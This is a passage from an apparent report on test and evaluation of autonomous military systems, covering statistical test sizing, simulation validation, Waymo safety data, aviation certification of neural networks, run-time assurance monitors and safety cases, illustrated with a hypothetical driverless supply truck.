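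The Pentagon recommends much the same sequence in its 2025 guidebook for developmental testers. Testers should start with a single component, such as the recogniser and its camera, and run it through a large batch of simulated cases to see roughly where it succeeds and fails. They then run their few expensive, realistic tests under the most informative conditions and compare the results with the simulation. If the two disagree, the usual cause is a wrong assumption in the simulator, which engineers should fix before repeating the batch. Once the results agree, the testers add more components or widen the conditions and repeat the process.

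The guidebook also recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer. In the car industry, the company that builds the vehicle usually also runs the simulations.

A simulator can produce a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that surrounds the driving software with lifelike traffic instead of playing out scripted scenes, as most simulators do. In about 6,000 episodes, a freely available driving program called Autoware Universe crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. But the developers gave the program the true position of every nearby object and the state of every traffic light, so they tested only its planning. Such a test would have missed the labelling errors in the Tempe crash.

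Any such number depends on how accurate the simulator is, so testers have to run the same scenario in the simulator and in reality and compare the results. The Department of Defense tells them to compare the spread as well as the average. A simulator can match the real average and still miss failures. Suppose the truck takes an average of 21 metres to stop on a wet gravel track, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the simulator gives the same average but a standard deviation of only half a metre. If the distances follow a bell curve, the real truck will hit a dummy 25 metres away about once in 11 attempts, while the simulated truck will practically never hit it.

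Simulations of cameras are harder to check against reality than simulations of brakes. A recogniser may do better or worse on computer-generated rain than on real rain, and a simulation that matches reality in one kind of weather may not match it in another. Some military software also behaves differently when run faster than real time, which removes much of the advantage of simulation. At real-time speed, a million one-minute scenarios would take a single computer almost two years. The department concludes that simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

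Live testing has its own limits. On a closed range, testers plan and control everything the truck encounters, so it rarely meets anything they have not thought of. Realistic exercises with other units are expensive and take a long time to arrange. The department also concedes that some enemy actions are hard to reproduce. Strong jamming can interfere with aircraft and phones outside the range, which restricts where and when testers can use it in peacetime.

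A partial solution is to drive a real truck on a real range while a computer simulates threats, for example by sending the truck's software a false report that its radio link has failed. This works well for radio and navigation but less well for the recogniser, because testers must insert an image of a person into the camera feed and again judge how realistic it is.

### How many clean runs are enough?

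Suppose the truck fails a fraction *p* of the time in some stated set of conditions. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent and the truck nevertheless has a clean record, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is lower than *p*. In general, for confidence *C*, the number of clean runs they need is

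n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. At 95 per cent confidence this is close to 3 divided by *p*, so a failure limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs. A single failure raises the number by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Suppose the army wants the truck to fail to stop for fewer than 1 in 100 people who step out 25 metres ahead. At 15 minutes per run, 299 runs would take about 75 hours, which is reasonable for a vehicle that could kill someone. But a truck with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the army's limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing all 299 runs without a failure. The truck must be far better than the requirement to pass reliably, or the testers can plan a longer test that allows for a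 few failures.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions in which the truck will work. If they send the same dummy out from behind the same bush 299 times, they learn little about how the truck will behave in other conditions.

The mix of conditions matters just as much. In the earlier example, the recogniser missed 20 per cent of people at dusk in rain, but only 2 per cent of its encounters took place then. If the testers copy that mix, about six of their 299 runs will be at dusk in rain. A truck that fails 20 per cent of the time in those conditions has a 26 per cent chance of passing all six, and six clean runs would only rule out a failure rate above 39 per cent. With 29 runs at dusk in rain, the testers would almost certainly see at least one failure.

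Completing 299 runs without a failure in each of the 720 combinations of light, weather, surface, clothing and speed would take more than 215,000 runs. That would be about six years of testing day and night for one hazard and one version of the software.

### Counting by the mile

The same calculation works for miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. If there were a single death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

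This is the easiest version of the test, since it requires only a clean record. Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing this, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars some 500 years. If it were only 5 per cent safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles. Less serious events are more common and so easier to measure. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

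If the army bought 20 supply trucks and each made two round trips every day, the fleet would cover about 540,000 miles a year. It would need about seven years without an injury to match the civilian injury benchmark, and about 500 years without a death to match the fatality benchmark.

So the safer a system is, the harder its safety is to prove by testing, because the failures that testers need to count hardly ever happen. Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the software reliability specialist Lorenzo Strigini points out in an email quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Developers update driving software many times in 12.5 years, and strictly speaking, testers must restart the count after each update. The human benchmark changes too. The US fatality rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

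Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show self-driving cars were safe through road tests alone before putting them on sale. They recommended combining road tests with simulation, scenario tests and small pilot schemes, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

### What Waymo can now show

Ten years later, one company has driven about that far. Waymo (2026) reports safety results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, while serving paying passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

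Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records and official mileage estimates for the same areas. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because, by a federal estimate, police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. The company's researchers describe this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles.

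| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but their airbags go off regardless, and airbag crashes fell by the same proportion as injury crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles for one. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

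Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so a separate study is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It uses the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared those with police records for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

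Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re together with Waymo. The study found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

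This evidence makes it hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the same city streets, but the size of the difference depends on the benchmark. Waymo's cars have injury crashes at similar rates in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), yet the company reports a 90 per cent reduction in the first city and 65 per cent in the second, mainly because its human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did 4 per cent worse than human drivers, though on a small sample. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

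Streetsblog also objects that human drivers are far too low a standard. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo compares its software with a model of such a driver in simulation, but it cannot make the same comparison using crash rates because nobody records how many miles attentive drivers cover. Quartz (2026) reports another complaint, that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The results also pool every software version since the service began, so they cannot show that the latest version is as safe as the average.

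The data is the weakest point for anyone outside the company. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues had to read the crash reports one by one, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

Waymo uses simulation, track tests and other evidence to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It uses these crash numbers only afterwards, to check whether its process works. The company also expanded gradually, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and starting limited service in Austin in 2024.

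### What an army lacks

Robotaxis build up a record of how they perform by doing the same job every day, but most military systems spend peacetime in storage, in training or on a range. The supply truck could haul food between bases for years and build up a useful record of how it behaves around pedestrians and other traffic. But that record would include little radio jamming and no drones searching for the truck, and an enemy can change the conditions in ways that no peacetime record covers. A munition that picks its own target may have no routine use at all.

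The army also has no agreed benchmark. Police forces across the United States have recorded crashes in roughly the same way for decades, and officials estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often soldiers hit civilians while driving supply trucks at night under threat of attack, or how often tired gunners misidentify a vehicle. The Department of Defense recommends measuring autonomous systems against human operators, but admits that suitable standards may not exist and that it is still developing the tools to set them.

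Even with perfect records, officers would have to agree on what to compare. A driverless truck that hits slightly more pedestrians than a soldier would is more dangerous for civilians on the road, but safer for the soldiers who used to drive it, because no driver can be killed in an ambush. The two groups might reasonably disagree about which measure to use. The size of Waymo's San Francisco benchmark shows how much can depend on a choice like this, even when counting only car crashes.

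The department suggests a cautious way to gain experience, much like Waymo's expansion from city to city. Testers would certify an autonomous system one task at a time, as the services do with people. The truck might start with daylight runs behind the lines and move on to night runs once it has a good record. This gathers evidence where mistakes do the least harm, but the record still wouldn't cover conditions at the front line.

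### Getting more from each test

Neither testing nor service will supply enough runs, so testers have to learn more from the runs they have. One way is to decide when to stop as the results come in, instead of fixing the number of runs at the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known method in his work for the US military during the Second World War.

Suppose the army would accept a truck that fails on 1 per cent of runs and reject one that fails on 10 per cent, and will tolerate a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good truck and a 5 per cent risk of passing the bad one. With a fixed plan, testers need 61 runs and pass the truck if it fails no more than twice. With Wald's method, they can pass it after 31 clean runs or reject it as soon as it fails twice within the first 19. They keep testing only while the results fall in between. They must set the rule in advance, because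 a programme manager who keeps testing until the results look good will pass bad trucks far more than 5 per cent of the time.

The department's guidebook uses "sequential testing" more broadly, to mean using the results of one batch of tests to choose the conditions for the next. It also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers take into account what they already know. They begin with a range of plausible failure rates, each with a probability, and adjust the probabilities after each run. If they start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, they need 298 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below 1 per cent, almost the same number as before.

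Suppose the truck has already completed 400 clean runs in a simulator. If the testers count each of these as half a real run, they need only 98 more on the track. If they count each as a tenth of a run, they need 258. The number of track runs needed depends almost entirely on this weight, which is a judgement about how closely the simulator resembles the real world. Insurers have a similar problem when a robotaxi company with a good record in one set of conditions moves into another. A contractor will argue for a high weight. The best defence is to base the weight on how well the simulator predicted earlier track results, and to publish the number of runs needed under several weights.

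The third remedy is to search for failures. Software can search thousands of simulated runs for conditions where the truck's behaviour changes abruptly. It might find that at dusk in rain the truck always stops for a soldier who appears more than 35 metres away, never stops for one closer than 20 metres, and is unpredictable in between. Track runs at 50 metres or at 10 would then waste money, so the testers should do nearly all their track runs between 20 and 35 metres.

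Stress tests are good at finding faults and showing commanders a system's limits, but they do not give its failure rate in service. A truck that fails half of the test runs designed to be hardest will not necessarily fail half the time on the road. To estimate the failure rate in service, testers must know how often each condition will occur, and in a war they can only guess.

### Harsher tests for uncrewed systems

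Military testers may have one advantage over robotaxi companies, which test on streets full of other people. CNAS pointed out, when it called for new test safety rules, that a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle need not endanger a crew. Test pilots approach the limits of an aircraft's envelope in small steps partly because they are on board. Testers of an uncrewed vehicle can go directly to those limits and beyond them.

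This means testers could cut the supply truck's radio on a bend at full speed, cover half its cameras with mud, or let a team playing the enemy paint false markings that lead it into a ditch. They could repeat the run until the truck crashes, then examine the recorded data to see what the software was doing. The aim would be to find out how the driving software fails, whereas the crash tests that car makers have long run show how well a vehicle's body protects its passengers.

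The advantage is smaller for some systems than for others. CNAS acknowledges that a failure can still be expensive and disrupt operations, and a programme with only three prototypes will not want to lose one early in testing. An uncrewed truck can run over a range worker, and an uncrewed aircraft can leave the range. If the system carries live weapons, testers need strict limits whether or not anyone is on board. Harsh tests therefore suit cheap vehicles that a programme buys in large numbers, and it would make sense to budget for spare test vehicles from the start.

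## How civil aviation approves systems that contain learned components

Airliners almost never crash because of their software, so regulators can't judge it by counting crashes, as researchers can with robotaxis. The usual limit for a fault that could destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an aircraft met this limit, testers would need about three billion flight hours without such a fault. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying day and night, would take some 340 years. Regulators therefore look closely at how a company specified, wrote and checked its software, as well as at how the finished aircraft flies. This approach works very well for ordinary code, but important parts of it don't work for neural networks.

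### Stricter checks for worse failures

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed or misbehaved. The worst effect sets the software's design assurance level, and the level determines how much evidence the company must produce. American and European regulators both accept DO-178C, a software standard from 2011, which has these requirements:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
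|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, with proof that each one matters on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

At level C and above, engineers must also trace each piece of code to a detailed requirement, and that requirement to something the aircraft needs to do.

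Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up. At level A, three tests are enough for that decision. The warning must sound when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and stay silent when it is low with its wheels down or high with its wheels up. These tests show that both height and wheel position affect the result.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests ran. If a line never ran, the testers have missed a test, the engineers have missed a requirement, or the line should not be there. The method can therefore catch behaviour that nobody asked for.

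### Why a neural network defeats these checks

To write an ordinary program that finds the runway in camera images during landing, engineers would break the task into smaller requirements, such as finding long straight edges, until each was simple enough to turn into code. With a neural network, they skip this step. Training sets the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. There may be millions of weights, and engineers cannot tell which requirement a particular one meets.

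The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges this in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. Designers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and check that the detailed requirements cover everything in the general ones. They can do neither with a neural network, because the only detailed description of what it does is the network itself.

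Measuring code coverage fails for a different reason. For every image, the code that runs a network multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats this for each layer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. Testing the network on one photograph of a cornfield would be enough, but would show almost nothing about whether it can find a runway. If the network mistakes straight roads for runways, testers can't detect this from coverage, because the error leaves no code unused.

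Engineers can measure how often a learned component is wrong, but the error rates are far higher than aviation allows. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares an image classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time with a common safety target of one error in a billion. An error rate per image is not directly comparable to a failure rate per flight hour, but a little more training will not close a gap this large. The report concludes that engineers must design the whole system to be safe even though its learned component is not reliable enough, for example by adding radar or by having the component signal when it is unsure.

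### The FAA starts with small cases

The FAA separates "learned" systems, which engineers train and then freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in flight. It expects to approve learned systems under its existing regulations, with new kinds of evidence. Engineers may retrain a learned system on data collected in service, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. Learning systems are a lower priority and may need new regulations, because nobody can check each version before it flies.

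The agency has not written general rules for learned components. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence in an "issue paper" and plans to turn the lessons into guidance. The roadmap scheduled the first papers on common uses for early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. It estimated that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

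One early case was a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The FAA and Collins chose this tool because the risk was low. It is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results to the FAA, which approved a way of showing compliance.

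Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a "pathfinder". It established a route to approval but avoided the hardest problems. Level D does not require engineers to trace code to detailed requirements or to measure coverage. Collins could also check the network's answers against an existing algorithm. A network that identifies runways in photographs could not be checked this way, because no algorithm gives the correct answer for every photograph.

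The FAA wants applicants to set measurable requirements for the finished network, including its expected error, how confident one can be in its output, and how much a small change in the input alters that output. Applicants must also show that their data covers the full range of valid inputs.

### Europe's duties on developers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance instead of individual projects. Its March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work under their supervision. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the paper that adds more advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Consultation on the draft closed in August.

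These papers are not binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would connect these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include the second proposal when it listed its recent work for a conference that September.

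According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to do the following:

- **Data:** set requirements for completeness, accuracy and labelling, and check that the data suits the conditions in which the system will work.
- **Training:** train the network before installing it, and keep records that let an auditor trace how each version came about.
- **Verification:** test the network on independent data, including noisy and unusual inputs, and put a number on how much worse it might do on new data.
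- **Installation:** show that converting the network to run on an aircraft's computer has not made it worse.
- **Use:** explain the network's outputs well enough for people to act on them, and record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

The duty to use representative data is particularly hard to check. A research project for EASA found a "notable lack of tools" for measuring whether a dataset is complete and representative. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives developers little guidance on turning assumptions about an aircraft's operations into requirements for a network. A developer can therefore document a dataset thoroughly without knowing whether it has enough examples of particular conditions, such as wet runways at dusk.

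EASA will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if developers trained them beforehand on labelled examples.

### A shared standard, still in draft

Manufacturers want one standard that satisfies both regulators, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing one for machine learning since 2019. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a process for managing data, training the model and checking the result, and connects that process to the existing standards for software and hardware.

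Progress on the standard has been slow. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's project page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. The first edition will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C. It will leave out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately.

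EASA worries that the draft standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs. DO-178C could rely on process because engineers had decades of experience linking good process to good code. Nobody has that experience with neural networks yet, so the FAA's concern seems justified.

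### Guarding the network with something simpler

If engineers cannot show that a network will always behave safely, they can try to stop its mistakes from causing harm. In run-time assurance, a simple, well-tested monitor intervenes when the network is about to take the aircraft outside safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. The main controller, which may be a network or a human pilot, proposes a command. The monitor checks whether the aircraft could still be kept safe after carrying it out. If so, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a trusted backup controller takes over, or a filter changes the command by as little as possible.

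The switching rule is the hard part, because a monitor that waits for the aircraft to break a limit acts too late. A car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues define a "safe set", which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The monitor must switch to the backup before the system leaves this set.

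Suppose a neural network flies a small drone that must stay at least 10 metres above flat ground. The backup can only stop a descent, which it does with an upward acceleration *a* of 10 m/s². If the drone is descending at speed *v* and the backup takes *t* seconds to start working, the drone needs a height of at least

h = 10 + vt + v² / 2a

With a half-second delay, a drone needs 40 metres of altitude when descending at 20 metres a second and 70 metres when descending at 30. If the drone is at 60 metres and the network commands a dive at 30 metres a second, the monitor must intervene before the drone reaches that speed, even though it is still far above its minimum altitude.

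This formula does not depend on how the network works. Engineers can verify the monitor and backup once, then retrain the network without repeating that work, which is a big advantage for software that changes often. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. If the network keeps steering the drone toward the ground, the backup may prevent every crash, but the drone will complete little of its mission.

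The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic and asks why a safe backup shouldn't be used all the time. The backup usually does a much smaller job. The drone's backup, for example, can stop a descent but can't search a valley for a missing soldier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not have the same functions.

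### What must be true of the monitor

The guarantee is only as good as the monitor and its assumptions. Several things have to hold:

- **It needs its own view of the danger.** If the monitor gets the drone's height from the same network that flies it, one mistake can defeat both.
- **Its model of the aircraft must be accurate.** If ice or battle damage halves the backup's upward acceleration, the drone descending at 20 metres a second needs 60 metres, not 40.
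- **It must decide in time.** A perfect calculation that finishes after the drone has left the safe set is useless.
- **The backup must work wherever the monitor might call on it.** A recovery that needs a clear sky above is unsafe under a bridge or another aircraft.
- **It must rarely step in by mistake.** An automatic system that acts on a false reading can cause a crash itself, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

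Since safety now depends on the monitor and backup, engineers have to build both to the level the hazard requires, which is level A if a failure could be catastrophic. This pushes them towards simple designs, which tend to be cautious. The drone's monitor, for example, might always have to assume the worst wind and the largest sensor error, and so forbid many safe manoeuvres. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors "a major bottleneck" and propose letting the monitor and the learned component share information while keeping the formal guarantee.

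### The F-16 and the X-62A

The best military evidence for this approach comes from a piloted aircraft, the F-16. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The system took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

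These saves are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. The problem was manageable because the ground doesn't move, the Air Force has mapped it, and engineers know very well how an F-16 responds to its controls. Pulling up is also nearly always safer than hitting the ground. The system works regardless of why the aircraft is diving, so a similar one could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

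The X-62A comes closer to that. It is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) flew it with machine-learning software on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 mph. DARPA did not announce which side won, but it reported that the safety pilots on board, who could take over at any time, did not have to do so during the dogfights.

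Over those flights, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It could do this partly because the aircraft had automatic safety limits and people ready to take control. A civil manufacturer could hardly have made so many changes under the ordinary approval process.

The flights are much weaker evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 had been faultless and had used identical software, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 13 per cent per flight. An aircraft without safety pilots would also lose its most flexible backup. Engineers can get the automatic limits wrong, as the STPA team found with the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft.

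### When there is no simple check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional monitors often check a system against a second source of information. For example, a monitor can measure height with an altimeter. It has no comparable instrument for checking whether an image contains a runway, and computer vision has no straightforward alternative to a neural network. The paper describes three kinds of partial check.

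One kind of monitor checks for conditions outside the operating domain, such as thick fog. This helps, but the network can still fail on a clear day. A second kind compares each new image with the training data and rejects unfamiliar ones, but networks sometimes handle unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. A third checks for signs that the network itself is failing, such as a runway that disappears from one frame to the next. Many monitors of the last two kinds also learn from data, so engineers must again approve a component whose behaviour they cannot trace to requirements.

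Sometimes a designer can avoid the problem by giving the system an easier task. The supply truck, for example, could use a simple lidar check to brake for anything solid in its path, whether the recogniser labels it a soldier, a bush or a bicycle. Such a check might have prevented the crash in Tempe, where the software kept relabelling the woman. It would also cause more false stops, perhaps for tall grass or thick dust.

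A weapon that must distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle cannot use this method, because it needs the label itself. A second network could check the first, but if both learned from similar photographs, the same camouflage may fool both.

### What suits military systems

Run-time assurance suits military functions that have a limit a simple sensor can measure and a safe action that is nearly always available. One example is keeping a drone above the ground. Another is keeping an autonomous weapon within the area and time its commander intends, as Directive 3000.09 requires. A clock and a navigation system can check those limits, and the weapon can hold fire when it reaches them. Designers would still have to plan for an enemy who jams or falsifies satellite signals, because the monitor would then have the wrong position for the weapon.

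The method works poorly for tasks that have no safe fallback. It is dangerous for a ship's gun to stop firing during an attack, or for a supply truck to stop on an exposed bridge. Engineers may then need several backups and a rule for choosing between them, and each addition makes the "simple" part of the system harder to verify.

Defence programmes could adopt most of EASA's duties on data, training and verification now, with little change. Keeping an independent test set and checking the converted network make sense for a network that steers a truck as well as one that lands an airliner. Defence programmes would need to add protection against deliberate attack, which the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard leaves out. They would also have to set their own limits on risk because, as the National Academies committee observed, people may tolerate a different level of risk from the same aircraft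 in military use than in commercial service.

Neither the draft standard nor EASA's initial policy covers learned components at levels A and B. Civil aviation does not yet know how to approve a network for a task as dangerous as choosing targets, where a mistake could kill dozens of civilians. An army that wants such a network can borrow the monitors and the record-keeping, but it would have to justify the network's choice of targets by other means.

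## Safety cases as arguments for fielding a system

An army that has no civil standard to follow can write a safety case, which sets out why it believes a weapon is safe enough, and let other people look for flaws in the reasoning. British regulators have required safety cases for decades in nuclear power, offshore oil and defence, and developers of driverless vehicles now write them too. The method has serious critics. In 2006 a British military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan because of a danger that its completed safety case should have identified.

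### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It contains:

- a top claim, such as "the truck is acceptably safe to carry supplies from the depot to forward units";
- the context that limits this claim, including the version of the truck, the operating domain and the meaning of "acceptably safe";
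- sub-claims that would together make the top claim true;
- evidence for the lowest sub-claims, such as test results or service records;
- stated doubts, which engineers often call "defeaters".

In a set of templates for British defence, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish doubts that contradict a claim from doubts that break the link between the claim and its evidence. If the truck runs over a dummy, the claim that it always stops is false. If the testers dressed every dummy in bright orange, the truck may still stop for soldiers in camouflage, but the tests don't show that it will.

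Most writers draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed, rectangles hold the claims, rounded boxes hold the context and circles hold the evidence. Arrows lead from the top claim down to whatever supports it. A rival notation from the consultancy Adelard, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, gives writers a place to explain why a set of sub-claims is enough to establish the claim above.

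An argument may suit learned components better than a checklist. Many industrial safety standards grade each safety function by risk and list the precautions engineers must take at each grade. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the strictest grade allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, while learned classifiers usually misclassify at least one input in 1,000. Engineers therefore have to explain what else in the system would catch the classifier's mistakes.

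### A fragment for the supply truck

The supply truck's engineers could argue that it is safe by addressing each hazard in turn. One hazard is that the truck cannot stop before it reaches a person. To address it, the engineers might rely on three sub-claims about people who step out 25 metres ahead of the truck. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
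| In clear daylight, the truck fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 100 people | 299 track runs without a failure | The testers used only five kinds of clothing |
| At dusk in rain, the truck fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 100 people | 6 track runs and 400 simulated runs without a failure | Nobody has compared the simulated rain with real rain |
| The brakes of trucks in service work as well as the brakes in the tests | A plan to inspect the brakes every month | Units near the front may skip inspections |

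The evidence about dusk in rain is weak. Six clean runs rule out only a failure rate above 39 per cent, so the claim depends almost entirely on the simulator. If simulated rain is easier on the cameras than real rain, the 400 simulated runs may be poor evidence. Strong evidence about daylight doesn't make up for this, because the truck is safe only if all three sub-claims are true. A test report that gave only the total, 705 runs with no failures, would hide this weakness.

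Better evidence would take a long time to collect. If dusk lasts half an hour and each run takes 15 minutes, testers can fit in two runs an evening. If it rains on two evenings a week, they will need about 75 weeks to complete 299 runs at dusk in the rain.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes five ways to deal with a doubt. The truck's engineers could:

- show that the doubt is mistaken, by filming real rain at dusk and finding that the recogniser does equally well on the simulated version;
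- change the design or the argument, by adding a simple lidar check that brakes for anything solid, or by removing dusk in rain from the operating domain;
- give reasons to trust the evidence, such as the simulator's record of predicting track results in other weather;
- rely on the users, by having the depot check the forecast before each trip, and then show that the depot really does so;
- monitor the truck in service and record every late stop.

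Monitoring alone would be a poor choice here, since the first late stop might kill someone. The engineers should probably exclude rain at dusk from the operating domain until the testers have done more runs. Commanders would then at least know that nobody has shown the truck to be safe in those conditions.

### UL 4600 and driverless vehicles

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. A company that follows it must write a safety case covering a long list of topics, from machine learning to maintenance, or explain why a topic doesn't apply. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that show whether the safety case's claims still hold. It sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark for a recogniser.

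Bloomfield and colleagues count UL 4600 among the standards that set objectives and let developers decide how to show they have met them. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows the best way to test a learned component, but it also means two companies can both follow the standard and produce arguments of very different strength.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, rests on five sub-claims. The first four are that the vehicle drives well when everything works, stays safe when something fails, gets better as the company learns from problems, and copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The fifth is that the company itself deserves trust, which matters because the company produces nearly all the evidence.

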